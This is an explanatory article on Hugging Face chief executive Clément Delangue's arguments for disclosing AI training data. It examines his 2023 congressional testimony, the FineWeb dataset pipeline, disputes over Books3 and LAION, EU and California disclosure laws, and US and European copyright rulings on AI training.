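# Clément Delangue on open training data, dataset transparency and creator consent

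## Who is Clément Delangue, and what does he want disclosed about training data?

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur and the chief executive of Hugging Face, a US company he founded in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. Developers use its website, the Hub, to share AI models, the data that go into them, and small applications. In June 2023 Delangue counted over 200,000 models and 50,000 datasets there. By September 2026 the site had more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, with 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

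Delangue argues that AI developers should disclose the data they use to train their systems. Outsiders could then check the systems for bias and other faults, and writers and artists could find out whether a developer had used their work.

Delangue has a commercial interest in disclosure. Hugging Face is a for-profit company that lets people share models and datasets openly for free, and it sells computing, storage and business accounts. When developers publish more models and datasets, other people have more reason to use its Hub. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the price at about 86 times revenue. The purchase is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia describes itself as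 the Hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 250 open datasets there, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026). The case for disclosure could still be right, but a norm of publishing training data would also lead more developers to use Hugging Face.

### Open weights, secret data

Training data are the text, images, code or other material from which an AI model learns. During training, a program shows the model examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples better. A briefing for the Virginia General Assembly lists some public collections that developers use, including Common Crawl, an archive of copied web pages, and ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures. Companies also assemble their own datasets.

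A trained model's weights work without the training data, so a developer can publish the weights for anyone to download and keep the data secret. This is called an "open weights" model. Someone who downloads it can run and modify it, but can't get a list of its training sources from the weights.

Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download the weights of Llama 2, for example, which came out in 2023. Meta described the training data in one paragraph and added a page of safety and bias analysis, according to Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 memo by Yacine Jernite, who leads the company's work on machine learning and society. Meta had said more about the data for the first Llama. Between the two releases, a copyright lawsuit brought up Meta's use of Books3, a collection of pirated books.

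Jernite found the same decline in disclosure at other large developers. Google made the data for its 2019 T5 models fully reproducible, published a datasheet and some analysis for its first PaLM model in 2022, and described the data for PaLM 2 in a single sentence in 2023. OpenAI disclosed some information about the data for its first GPT model but none for GPT-4. Anthropic had published nothing about the training data of its Claude models.

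### Four levels of disclosure

"Disclosing training data" can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate four of them:

- Documentation: a written account of a dataset's origin, contents, processing and limits, often in a standard format called a datasheet. DeepMind published one with its Gopher language model in 2021 and kept the data to itself.
- A public summary of sources: a list of the main places the data came from, with rough sizes. The EU now requires one from companies that offer general-purpose AI models.
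- Access for approved researchers: the developer keeps control of the data and opens them to people with a suitable research purpose. The full ROOTS corpus, the training text of the open model BLOOM, is available on these terms.
- Full release: anyone can download the data. The non-profit EleutherAI did this with the Pile, a large text collection, and Hugging Face later did it with a web dataset of its own, FineWeb.

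Real releases often fall between these. Google first released C4, the web text used to train T5, as a script that rebuilds the dataset. This meant Google didn't have to redistribute other people's pages, but only people with enough computing power could run the script. LAION, whose image collection was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, publishes captions and links, and users download the images themselves. The ROOTS corpus also has a public search tool that shows snippets with sensitive details blanked out, so people can search for their own name or text without having a copy of the data.

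Jernite points out that a single document can usefully convey only so much about a corpus of millions to trillions of items. A datasheet can show that a dataset contains news sites, but a novelist who wants to know about one particular book will usually need a search tool or the data itself.

### The 2023 testimony

Delangue made his fullest statement on these issues to the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives on 22 June 2023. In the *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he is firmest about documentation. He writes that all AI systems, however open or closed, "require mechanisms" for understanding and communicating what they are. These include detailed documentation of models, datasets and every other relevant component, written so that many kinds of reader can follow it. He gives three reasons. Having to write down serious risks discourages developers from going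 further in an unsafe direction, documenting a system makes them consider values they might otherwise overlook, and the documentation leaves a record for later review.

He offers the Hub's practices as the template. The Hub has more than 250,000 "model cards", short standard descriptions of models, and datasheets are the equivalent for data. He doesn't specify what a datasheet must contain, and his only example of something worth recording is funding sources.

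His language is softer on access to the data themselves. He writes that broader access to models and training datasets lets researchers and users understand systems better, audit them and reduce risks, while closed systems can hide "illegal and harmful data". He is arguing for openness here, but he does not call it a duty. He also concedes the main objection, that a "fully open system with broader access can attract malicious actors." His answer is to combine documentation, community moderation and gating, in which a publisher decides who may download something. For sensitive material, this puts him closer to access for approved researchers than to full release.

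Delangue treats documentation as a requirement for everyone, and recommends access and release. He doesn't mention a separate public list of sources. The relevant part of his testimony has "Mandates" in its heading, but he proposes no statute and names no regulator to enforce one. He mostly asks Congress for money and guidance: more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a public research computing programme and support for shared public data.

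In the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the chairman, Frank Lucas, asked Delangue how Congress could avoid rules that stifle innovation. Delangue replied that regulation should target specific uses and sectors where the risks are higher, as with software, and leave the general technology alone. A legal duty to document every training dataset would conflict with that answer, because it would regulate the general technology. His support for documentation is compatible with it if he meant a professional norm, or a legal duty for risky uses only, but he didn't say which.

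His spoken statement made larger claims for openness than the written text. "Open science and open source prevents black box systems," he told the committee, adding that they make companies more accountable and help to promote copyright and reward artists. He mentioned "opt-in/opt-out datasets", from which creators can withhold their work, as one of the tools. He later told Representative Summer Lee that when developers share models and datasets, other people can report biases the original builders would have missed.

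He gave less evidence about data than about models. His main example of openness helping safety was University of Maryland research on watermarking, which marks a model's text so that software can recognise it later. The researchers used OPT, a language model that Meta had released, and needed the model rather than its training data. He also cited a Stanford University study that scored developers against the draft EU AI Act. BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, scored above 75%, while several closed developers scored below 25%. Hugging Face co-led BigScience. Much of the score was for disclosure, so it is not surprising that the developers who disclosed most did best.

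### After the hearing

In September 2023 Delangue attended the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, convened to prepare legislation. CDIA's *Topics and Issues* also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who three years later announced the purchase of Delangue's company, as attendees. Hugging Face includes Delangue's kickoff statement for the forum among its policy papers. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer told the press there was agreement that government must play a role in regulating AI, which is much vaguer than what Delangue had asked for in June.

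In an interview with TIME the same year, he made the argument in political terms. He said the biggest risk is that power and understanding become concentrated in a few hands, and that regulators can't regulate something "that they don't have transparency into". He again defended degrees of openness, describing a feature of the Hub that lets a developer share a model with a chosen group, for research only.

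His emphasis changes after 2023. TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025) reports that in June 2025 he described datasets as a growing activity. Video datasets were the fastest-growing category on the Hub, because of demand from developers of video models and from robotics. In that interview he argued for openness on economic grounds, saying that US laboratories each pay for the same expensive training, while Chinese ones such as DeepSeek spread the cost by releasing their work. In a later conversation with Turing Post, he compared open weights to an engine and a closed commercial service to a whole car, and said he expects tens of millions of people, perhaps 100 million, to build AI themselves.

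These arguments are about who gets to build and at what cost. A developer could satisfy all of them by releasing a model's weights, even while keeping its training data secret. As far as the public record shows, Delangue has not withdrawn anything he told Congress, but he has made few statements of his own about disclosing training data since 2023. His staff have made the detailed case since then.

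### The minimum Hugging Face proposes

In a 2023 memo, Jernite calls for "minimum meaningful public transparency standards", based on what existing and proposed laws would need in order to work. Under EU privacy law, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but only if they know the company has it. EU copyright law lets creators opt out of automated copying, but they have little reason to do so if they can't see whether anyone respects their choice. Courts judging a discriminatory system would need to look at how its makers chose the data. Buyers can't trust a model's test scores without knowing whether its training data included the test questions, which would inflate the scores.

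He made this concrete in February 2024 at a briefing for the National AI Advisory Committee, a body that advises the US president. The organisers asked four speakers what minimum standard should apply to model creators, as NAIAC's *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024) records. Jernite's answer, which he published as Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, comes down to two questions for any AI system:

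- What datasets did the developer use, how large are they, and what was each one for?
- Where did the data in them come from, and under what conditions did the developer obtain them?

The answers would cover the data used at every stage of development, including fine-tuning and testing. They would separate scraped web pages from licensed material, users' data and data the developer made itself.

Jernite is more definite than Delangue was in his testimony, and he draws the line between required and recommended disclosure in a different place. He wants the two answers from everyone. He would "strongly" encourage fuller documentation, statistical measurements, search tools and direct access in general, and require them for systems with more sensitive uses. Delangue never called for compulsory access. Jernite limits what he would require of everyone because heavier duties would be hard to apply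 to open, collaborative projects, which are also the projects the Hub hosts.

Business groups object even to documentation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told NIST, in comments on a draft standard, that detailed records of training data could breach licensing contracts and expose companies to more lawsuits. Jernite thinks his minimum avoids harm to privacy and trade secrets, and a list of sources does reveal much less than the data. The worry about lawsuits is harder to answer, because disclosure is partly meant to let rights holders learn whether a company copied their work, and those who find that it did may well sue. Jernite himself had named fear of legal exposure as one reason developers stay silent.

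### What the law now requires

The EU and California have both since made some disclosure compulsory. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Open-weights developers are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements, but they must still publish this summary. The European Commission issued a mandatory template in July 2025, according to *The AI Training Data Disclosure Act*, an online briefing. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, but they may describe licensed data in general terms. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

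California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that their developers released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on its website, including:

- their sources or owners
- the approximate number of data points
- whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information
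- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when it collected them

The bill sets no penalty of its own.

As written, California's rules come quite close to requiring answers to Jernite's two questions, and closer than the EU's on the terms of acquisition. Their weakness is the phrase "high-level". A company can write that its data came from "publicly available sources on the internet" and argue that it has complied, but a photographer learns nothing from that. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents leaves out the practices and reasoning by which developers chose and shaped the data, and that accountability depends on those too.

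Neither law gives outside researchers a right to inspect the data. The audits and bias reports that Delangue described to Congress require that access, which researchers still get only if developers choose to give it.

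## Does open training data make AI developers accountable?

Delangue told the House committee that openness "prevents black box systems" and makes companies accountable. For open training data to have that effect, a developer must publish its data, and outsiders must examine it, find a fault, trace the fault to a particular product, and get the developer to fix it or pay for the harm. Delangue addressed only one of the steps between publication and accountability, when he said that other people can "report biases that maybe the initial model builders wouldn't see."

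Each step toward accountability requires something besides the data. Finding faults requires skill and computing power. Rumman Chowdhury, who once ran machine learning accountability at Twitter, testified beside Delangue before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. She said that there were too few trained auditors and that companies often silence outside testers by threatening to sue. Tracing a fault requires a record of which models used the data. A remedy usually requires a law or a court, because developers can ignore bias reports.

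Chowdhury also had good evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss. When Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its photo-cropping model, people found that a single dot on a picture could change the crop and that the model tended to crop out people in camouflage, neither of which her team of PhDs had thought of. But Twitter had opened up a model rather than its training data and had asked for the reports, so it was presumably ready to act on them.

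### How Hugging Face built FineWeb

FineWeb, the web dataset that Hugging Face first released in April 2024, is a good test of the argument because the company published nearly everything about it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into 15 trillion tokens of English text:

1. They extracted the main text from each page's raw code. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but it contained too many menus and too much boilerplate.
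2. They dropped pages on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a classifier didn't rate as clearly English, and pages with signs of poor quality or heavy repetition. This left about 36 trillion tokens.
3. They removed near-duplicate pages within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion.
4. They applied further quality rules, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation. This left 15 trillion.
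5. They replaced email addresses and public IP addresses with dummy ones.

The duplicate removal uses a method called MinHash. Software breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in at least one group match. If the pages' five-word sequences have a similarity of *s*, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% for pages that are 75% similar and 98.8% for pages that are 85% similar.

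### Testing the filters on small models

To choose between versions of the dataset, Penedo and colleagues trained small language models that differed only in their training text. Each model had 1.71 billion weights. Most comparisons used about 28 billion tokens, and the larger comparisons used 350 billion. For each version, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged their scores on eight standard tests of common sense, reasoning and knowledge. They trained more than 70 models in all, using about 80,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

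The FineWeb team expected that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots together would produce better models. This cut the dataset to 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, but to the team's surprise, the resulting models scored little better than models trained with the duplicates left in. Using one snapshot from 2013, the team then trained one model on the text this process had kept and another on the text it had discarded, after removing duplicates within the discarded text. The model trained on the discarded text performed better. The kept pages had more advertising and more incoherent lists of keywords. FineWeb therefore removes duplicates only within each snapshot.

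Penedo and colleagues also tested the filters of C4, Google's older web dataset. Its rule of keeping only lines that end in punctuation gave the biggest gain of any single filter on one test, but it removed around 30% of the tokens. They left that rule out and wrote 16 candidate rules. The best three together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

The gains were larger for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens chosen for educational value. Meta's Llama 3 model graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and the team trained a small classifier to imitate the grades and kept pages that scored 3 or more. A model trained on this subset scored 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model trained on ordinary FineWeb scored 33% and 46%. Guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, so the FineWeb model had learned little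 of what that test measures and the FineWeb-Edu model somewhat more. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that larger experiments could give more reliable guidance.

Publishing all this answers much of Orr's complaint that a list of contents hides the choices behind a dataset. Anyone can rerun the processing code or download the test models, including those trained on rejected versions of the dataset. People can also see that the educational filter favours pages about teaching, history and culture over pages about business, entertainment and travel.

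Hugging Face chose FineWeb's quality filters by test scores, but a filter can raise scores while removing more of some people's writing than others'. In the dataset's documentation, *FineWeb*, the company explains that it avoided toxicity classifiers because they tend to wrongly flag text about particular social identities. It also avoided judging quality by similarity to sources such as Wikipedia because that tends to remove some dialects. FineWeb-Edu, however, uses a quality classifier, which may also remove some dialects. Outside researchers could measure the effect because both datasets are public.

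### What a reader of FineWeb can check

Every entry in FineWeb includes the page's web address, the date Common Crawl copied it and the snapshot it came from. The sample entry in the documentation is a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée, copied from allrecipes.co.uk on 15 October 2021. A publisher can search the addresses for its own site, and a researcher can check whether the questions from a test appear in the data.

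Hugging Face also reports problems in its own data. Penedo and colleagues found that "man" is more common than other gender terms and "christian" more common than other religious ones, and that religious words often appear next to words about dating. The company warns that some personal information very likely remains. It didn't try to remove phone numbers, because automatic matching caught too many other numbers.

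Ownership is much harder to check. An entry has no field for the author, the copyright holder or the page's terms of use. The address of the crème brûlée recipe identifies a website, but it doesn't show who wrote the recipe or who could license it. Hugging Face releases FineWeb under the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which lets people reuse the collection if they give credit. That licence covers the collection and can't grant rights that other people hold in the pages. Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre that keeps a copy of Common Crawl, tells its users that the data may include copyrighted or sensitive material and that they must respect the owners' rights.

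Publishing FineWeb on the Hub also doesn't show what went into a closed model, or whether OpenAI or Google trained on FineWeb. Jernite made this point about earlier datasets in his 2023 memo for Hugging Face, writing that journalists who want to examine a secretive company's data have to study an open developer's data instead. The Washington Post analysed C4 because it couldn't get the text used to train ChatGPT. Such analysis can teach the public a lot about web data in general, but it puts the scrutiny on the developer who disclosed its data, and a developer who kept its data secret can say that its own are different.

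People sometimes get a remedy from an open developer. In January 2025 Hugging Face removed websites from FineWeb after a cease-and-desist notice, though it didn't name them in its change log. Deleting pages from the hosted dataset doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or models they have already trained on it.

### The successors

Hugging Face has kept extending FineWeb, which by July 2025 had grown to 18.5 trillion tokens, with pages up to June of that year. FineWeb2 applies the same approach to other languages, and Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page lists more than 1,800 of them. Filters that suit English can damage text in another language, so the pipeline in *FineWeb2* (2025) sets its rules from statistics for each language. The team also released the text from before the final filtering, so speakers of a small language can inspect what that step removed.

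Hugging Face's team reports in *FinePDFs* (2025) that it had "effectively exhausted" Common Crawl's archive of ordinary web pages, so it took another 3 trillion tokens from PDF files. In January 2026 the team added FineTranslations, which pairs text from FineWeb2 with translations. According to InfoQ (2026), each entry keeps a reference to its source in Common Crawl, so a reader can trace a translated passage back to the original. Since April 2026 Common Crawl has also put parts of its raw archive on the Hub, which makes it easier to compare a finished dataset with the pages it came from.

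### Books3 and the cost of naming a source

The best-known case where disclosure led to a lawsuit involved Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser, an independent developer, published in 2020. EleutherAI included Books3 in the Pile, explained in its paper where the books came from, and documented each major part of the Pile in a separate datasheet. Meta named Books3 as a source in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model.

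Authors could now connect their books to a product. In July 2023 the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden and the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta. In their complaint, they used Meta's paper to show that the company had trained on Books3, and EleutherAI's paper to show that Books3 came from a pirate site. That September The Atlantic published a tool that let any writer search for their name. So the early steps of Delangue's argument worked well here, with help from a journalist who made the data searchable.

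The remedies were more limited. A Danish anti-piracy group got the main host of Books3 to take the dataset down, but other copies survived. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta on the central question of whether its training was fair use.

The lawsuit probably doesn't explain how little Meta disclosed about Llama 2, because Meta released the model eleven days after the authors sued, when its paper was probably all but finished. OpenAI had already withheld the data behind GPT-4 in March 2023. A more general fear of lawsuits is a plausible explanation, since artists had sued the makers of image generators that January, and so is ordinary commercial secrecy. Still, Books3 gave every developer a clear example of a company being sued after it named a source.

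Secrecy didn't protect Anthropic permanently, either. Authors sued the company in 2024, and evidence in the case showed that it had downloaded Books3 and millions of other pirated books. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A court can order a company to hand over documents, so outsiders can sometimes find out which copyrighted works a closed system contains, although Delangue had told Congress that they can't. But suing is slow and expensive, and authors need some grounds for suspicion first.

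### Tracing data into models

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has worked on tracing faults in a dataset to the models they affect. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) starts with a person whose details appear, with errors, in a training dataset. Someone trains a model on that dataset and publishes it on the Hub, a second developer adapts that model, and a third adapts the result. All three models may contain the person's details, but only the first is directly linked to the dataset.

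The CNIL planned to download the Hub's public listing of models and datasets and build a family tree from it, so that people could eventually find every model they might want to complain about. It scheduled the project to run until October 2025.

Delangue could fairly cite this kind of tree in support of openness, because nobody outside a closed company could draw one for its products. But the tree has gaps. Publishers on the Hub fill in a model's origins themselves and can leave them blank, and a company that trains a private product on an open dataset doesn't appear in the tree. The tree can also show only that a model *may* contain someone's data. Jernite noted in 2023 that removing information from a trained model was still an unsolved research problem, and that deleting it from future versions of the dataset was more reliable.

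### When the open data are harmful

LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion image links with captions, is the hardest case for advocates of full release. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse images. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a new version with 2,236 links removed.

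Thiel could do this work because LAION had published the links and its automated safety scores, which helped him choose images to compare with databases of known abuse material. A closed developer's training images might contain the same material without any outsider finding out. But LAION's links were available to everyone, so people who had used them to build a local copy may have had illegal images on their machines. Stability AI had already trained versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of the collection.

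I think the case supports outside inspection much more strongly than unrestricted download. LAION could have let child-safety organisations run their checks before release. Researchers with approved access, as with the ROOTS corpus, could have done the same afterwards without the links spreading so widely. Delangue's own defence of gating for sensitive material supports this view. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who gets access, and a publisher may prefer to refuse its critics.

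### Who can do the auditing?

FineWeb contains 18.5 trillion tokens, more than anyone could read, and takes up about 50 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer holds. Hugging Face also offers random samples, the smallest of which has 10 billion tokens and, at 27.6 gigabytes, fits on a laptop. That sample is good enough to estimate how much of the dataset is advertising, or which sites supply the most text. But it contains only about one token in 1,850, so it's nearly useless to a blogger looking for one article.

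That blogger needs an index of the whole dataset, which somebody has to pay for. Jernite's memo lists a public tool that already searches the Pile, C4 and the captions in LAION's collection, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) covers full-text search of training data. Skilled people are harder to find than software. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University told the House committee that overseers still had to learn how to request key training data, and added, "We don't know how to do that."

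### The costs and the profits of openness

Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy as well as legal ones. Penedo and colleagues write that companies often treat their methods of choosing data as closely guarded trade secrets. Their own results show why, since it took 80,000 hours of chip time to learn which filters work, and any competitor can now use the findings for free. This is a serious objection to making developers publish their full recipe, but a much weaker one to making them publish a list of sources, which reveals little about how they filtered the data.

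The legal risk is harder to dismiss, because the authors who sued Meta used a list of its sources against it. Shahin Farshchi, an investor at Lux Capital, told the committee that companies don't know whether training on certain datasets is illegal, and suggested that the government supply data they could safely use. Jernite wants clearer rules on public data for a similar reason. A disclosure law that applied to everyone wouldn't end the lawsuits, but it would keep candid developers from being at a disadvantage to competitors who stay quiet.

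Hugging Face bears few of these burdens and gains business from more open data, so it would lose little if other companies gave up their trade secrets. Farshchi also had an interest, because Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, as the committee's chairman mentioned when he introduced Delangue. Later in the hearing, Representative Ted Lieu said he didn't know how AI companies would make money if they had to make everything open source. Delangue had argued that open research made the United States the leader in AI, but that doesn't explain how the companies would make money, and Lieu moved on.

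Hugging Face's interest is a good reason to discount its general claims about accountability. That interest matters less for FineWeb, because sceptics can download the models and repeat the tests.

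## What does Delangue say about copyright, and does his distinction hold?

Delangue gave his view of copyright at the June 2023 hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, in reply to Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the House subcommittee on intellectual property. Issa objected to treating AI training as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. According to the official record, he asked whether it is fair use to absorb an entire textbook without paying, and whether anyone would defend "stealing 100% of all the works" ever made and calling it fair "because you stole big".

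Nobody did. Chowdhury called it wrong and agreed that developers should identify and pay the people who hold the rights to their training data. Issa said he was about to meet a group of songwriters who were "scared stiff", and asked for a last comment.

Delangue replied that some people describe Hugging Face as a giant library, and that society accepts library lending because it contributes to public progress. He said that giving access to protected works for open source and open science "should be accepted in our society because it contributes to public good", but that use for "private, commercial interests" "should be approached differently". He ran out of time before explaining "differently", which could mean asking permission, paying, or only disclosing what the developer used.

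He also called openness a partial solution, because "there is no way to know" which copyrighted works are in black box systems. "No way to know" was too strong, since Chowdhury had told Representative Zoe Lofgren earlier in the hearing that identifying protected material after training is difficult but possible, for example by matching images.

At the hearing Delangue didn't explain his opening claim that openness helps to reward artists, and his written testimony doesn't mention copyright or payment. His answer to Issa suggests a first step, since creators who can see that a developer used their work can ask for money. But if society accepts open uses as a public good, creators may get nothing for the uses they can see and would have to seek payment from closed developers, whose data they can't see. Requiring closed developers to disclose what they trained on would help creators do this,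 but Delangue didn't connect disclosure to payment.

### Two filings from his company

Hugging Face made two more statements on the subject that year. In September 2023 it answered a UK House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Its *Written evidence (LLM0019)* lists opportunities that are "not currently common in practice", the first of which is letting creators of data consent to the use of their work, get paid for it, or both. The company didn't propose a rule to bring this about.

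In November, Hugging Face told the US Copyright Office that generative models are "generally fair use when they train on large numbers of copyrighted works". In the passage Davis quotes in *AI companies have all kinds of arguments against paying for copyrighted content*, the company argues that training has a "broadly beneficial purpose" and that a model produces many kinds of output unrelated to the original work instead of replacing it. The company says it chose "generally" deliberately, because some facts would raise "tougher calls".

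That passage doesn't distinguish between public and commercial use. Its reasoning is about what a model can do, so it applies to closed commercial models as well as open ones. The filing and Delangue's answer are compatible if he was talking about what society should accept and the company about what the law allows. Someone can believe that commercial training is legal and that developers still owe creators something. But Issa had asked about fair use, so he could reasonably have understood Delangue's position on commercial developers as stricter than the one the company took five months later.

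The company's practice is closer to its filing than to Delangue's answer. FineWeb's licence, for example, lets businesses use the dataset in commercial products.

### How far the Hub resembles a library

A library buys a book or receives it as a gift, and only one reader at a time can borrow it. Anyone who downloads a dataset keeps a copy, and building the dataset requires copying too. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in its May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, that developers copy works when they download them, convert them to other formats and make filtered versions. Even LAION did this, although it publishes only links and captions. According to LAION's own documentation, its developers downloaded the images and "subsequently discarded" them, though one professor told the Office that they had never downloaded them. In the Office's view, deleting the copies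 afterwards doesn't change whether making them was infringement.

Libraries also have better catalogues than dataset hosting sites do. Knowing Machines (2023), a research project on training data, pointed the Copyright Office to an audit of dataset licensing by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found that popular hosting sites often omitted licences or listed the wrong one. A company trying to avoid data licensed only for non-commercial use could easily rely on a wrong label.

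A bigger problem with the comparison is that libraries lend books whether or not readers will make money from them. A lawyer can borrow a legal textbook and use it to advise a paying client. If the Hub really is like a library, commercial developers should be as welcome as researchers, so Delangue needs some other reason to treat them differently. Chowdhury told Issa that a person who borrows a book can't affect hundreds of millions of people as a model can, which is one possible reason. But open models also reach many people. The Copyright Office cites Hugging Face's own figure of more than 6 million downloads in a month for one version of Meta's Llama 3.

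US courts have ruled on an actual digital library. The Internet Archive, a non-profit, scanned printed books and lent the scans for free, normally to one reader at a time for each printed copy. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York held that this wasn't fair use, even though it accepted that the lending was non-commercial. In 2015 the same court had allowed Google, a commercial company, to scan millions of books for a search tool that shows short extracts. Who made a profit mattered less than whether the copies could replace the books, as the Archive's scans could and Google's extracts mostly couldn't.

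Open developers can also be commercial, as Meta and Hugging Face are. Delangue could repair his distinction by proposing that developers may use copyrighted works for free if they publish their models and data, but must pay if they keep them secret. The public would then get something in return for the exemption, but a novelist might not, because a free model that writes passable novels competes with her at least as much as a paid one.

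The Hub shares models as well as data, and a model can contain copies of works. The Copyright Office gives the example of an image generator that, given the name Ann Graham Lotz, produced a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data. The Office sees a strong argument that copying such a model's weights also copies the portrait. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a US judge refused to dismiss a claim against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, replied that Stable Diffusion can't hold all its training images, because its weights take up 4 gigabytes and the images about 80,000 gigabytes, but the model could still hold some of them.

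European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them, while the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the images used to train the model.

### Research datasets in commercial products

Critics of LAION call its work "data laundering". A non-profit collects protected works under rules meant for research and publishes the dataset, and companies then use it to build products without asking the creators. Hugging Face helped fund LAION-5B, as did Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

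EU law has two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access, and the owners can't opt out. Anyone else may do the same unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. Delangue's distinction is quite similar, although the EU rule depends on whether the copying is for research, not on whether the result is open.

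Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, tested the research exception in court. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency's website to check whether the picture matched its caption, although the website's terms banned automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION. It held that building the dataset was a step towards research and that LAION had pursued no commercial aim, since it published the dataset for free. Companies could use the dataset too, but the court found this irrelevant. A research organisation can lose the exception if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results, but Kneschke hadn't shown that this was true of LAION.

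The Hamburg appeal court rejected his appeal in December 2025. It held that LAION could rely on either exception, because the agency's ban was written in ordinary language and machines couldn't reliably read it in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

These rulings cover only LAION's own copying, which is the best reply to the laundering objection. A company that downloads the pictures to train a product makes new copies and needs its own legal basis. In the EU that is normally the general exception, which lets rightsholders opt out. The Copyright Office takes a similar view of US law, where the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

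This works in principle, but a photographer can't challenge a company's use of the dataset unless she knows about it, and a closed developer can keep that use secret. The company also avoids most of the work of collecting the data. The reply is therefore a good argument for making commercial developers disclose their sources.

The route from research to products also predates the current disputes. The law professor Edward Lee argues in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* that university researchers started the practice of training on large datasets with many copyrighted works, after discovering that bigger and more varied datasets produced better models. They weren't trying to help companies avoid paying. But the practice now supports a large industry, and its origins don't settle whether that industry should pay.

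Britain draws a sharper line, limiting its exception to non-commercial research. In response to a UK government consultation, EARE (2025), which campaigns for broader data mining rights, said this limit is difficult for researchers whose funding is mixed or whose goals aren't strictly non-commercial. *Copyright and AI* (2025), submitted to the same consultation by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, proposes an exception that doesn't separate commercial from non-commercial use. Someone would also have to enforce the distinction. When Lofgren suggested registering non-commercial users who test AI systems, Chowdhury said someone would have to follow up to make sure they stayed non-commercial.

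### What US law makes of the distinction

US courts weigh four factors when they decide whether a use is fair:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work
- how much of it the user took
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value

Delangue's distinction comes under the first factor, which also covers whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. A commercial use can still qualify.

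The Copyright Office's report gives his distinction some support. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, it finds that training may often be transformative, particularly when the model is for research or for tasks that don't replace the original works. The case is weaker for models whose outputs compete with those works. Sokler, in *US Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI Copyrightability*, quotes the Office's test, which depends on "what works were used, from what source, for what purpose" and on how the developer controls the outputs. Public benefit can help a developer's case under this test, but a free model whose outputs compete with the originals could still fail it.

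The report doesn't bind courts, and the Office released it only as a "pre-publication" version. The Office still hadn't released a final version by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025), which notes that the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. Bruni (2026) explains in *Training on Trial* that both judges treated training on lawfully acquired works as fair use, but differed on pirated copies and on how to assess market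 harm.

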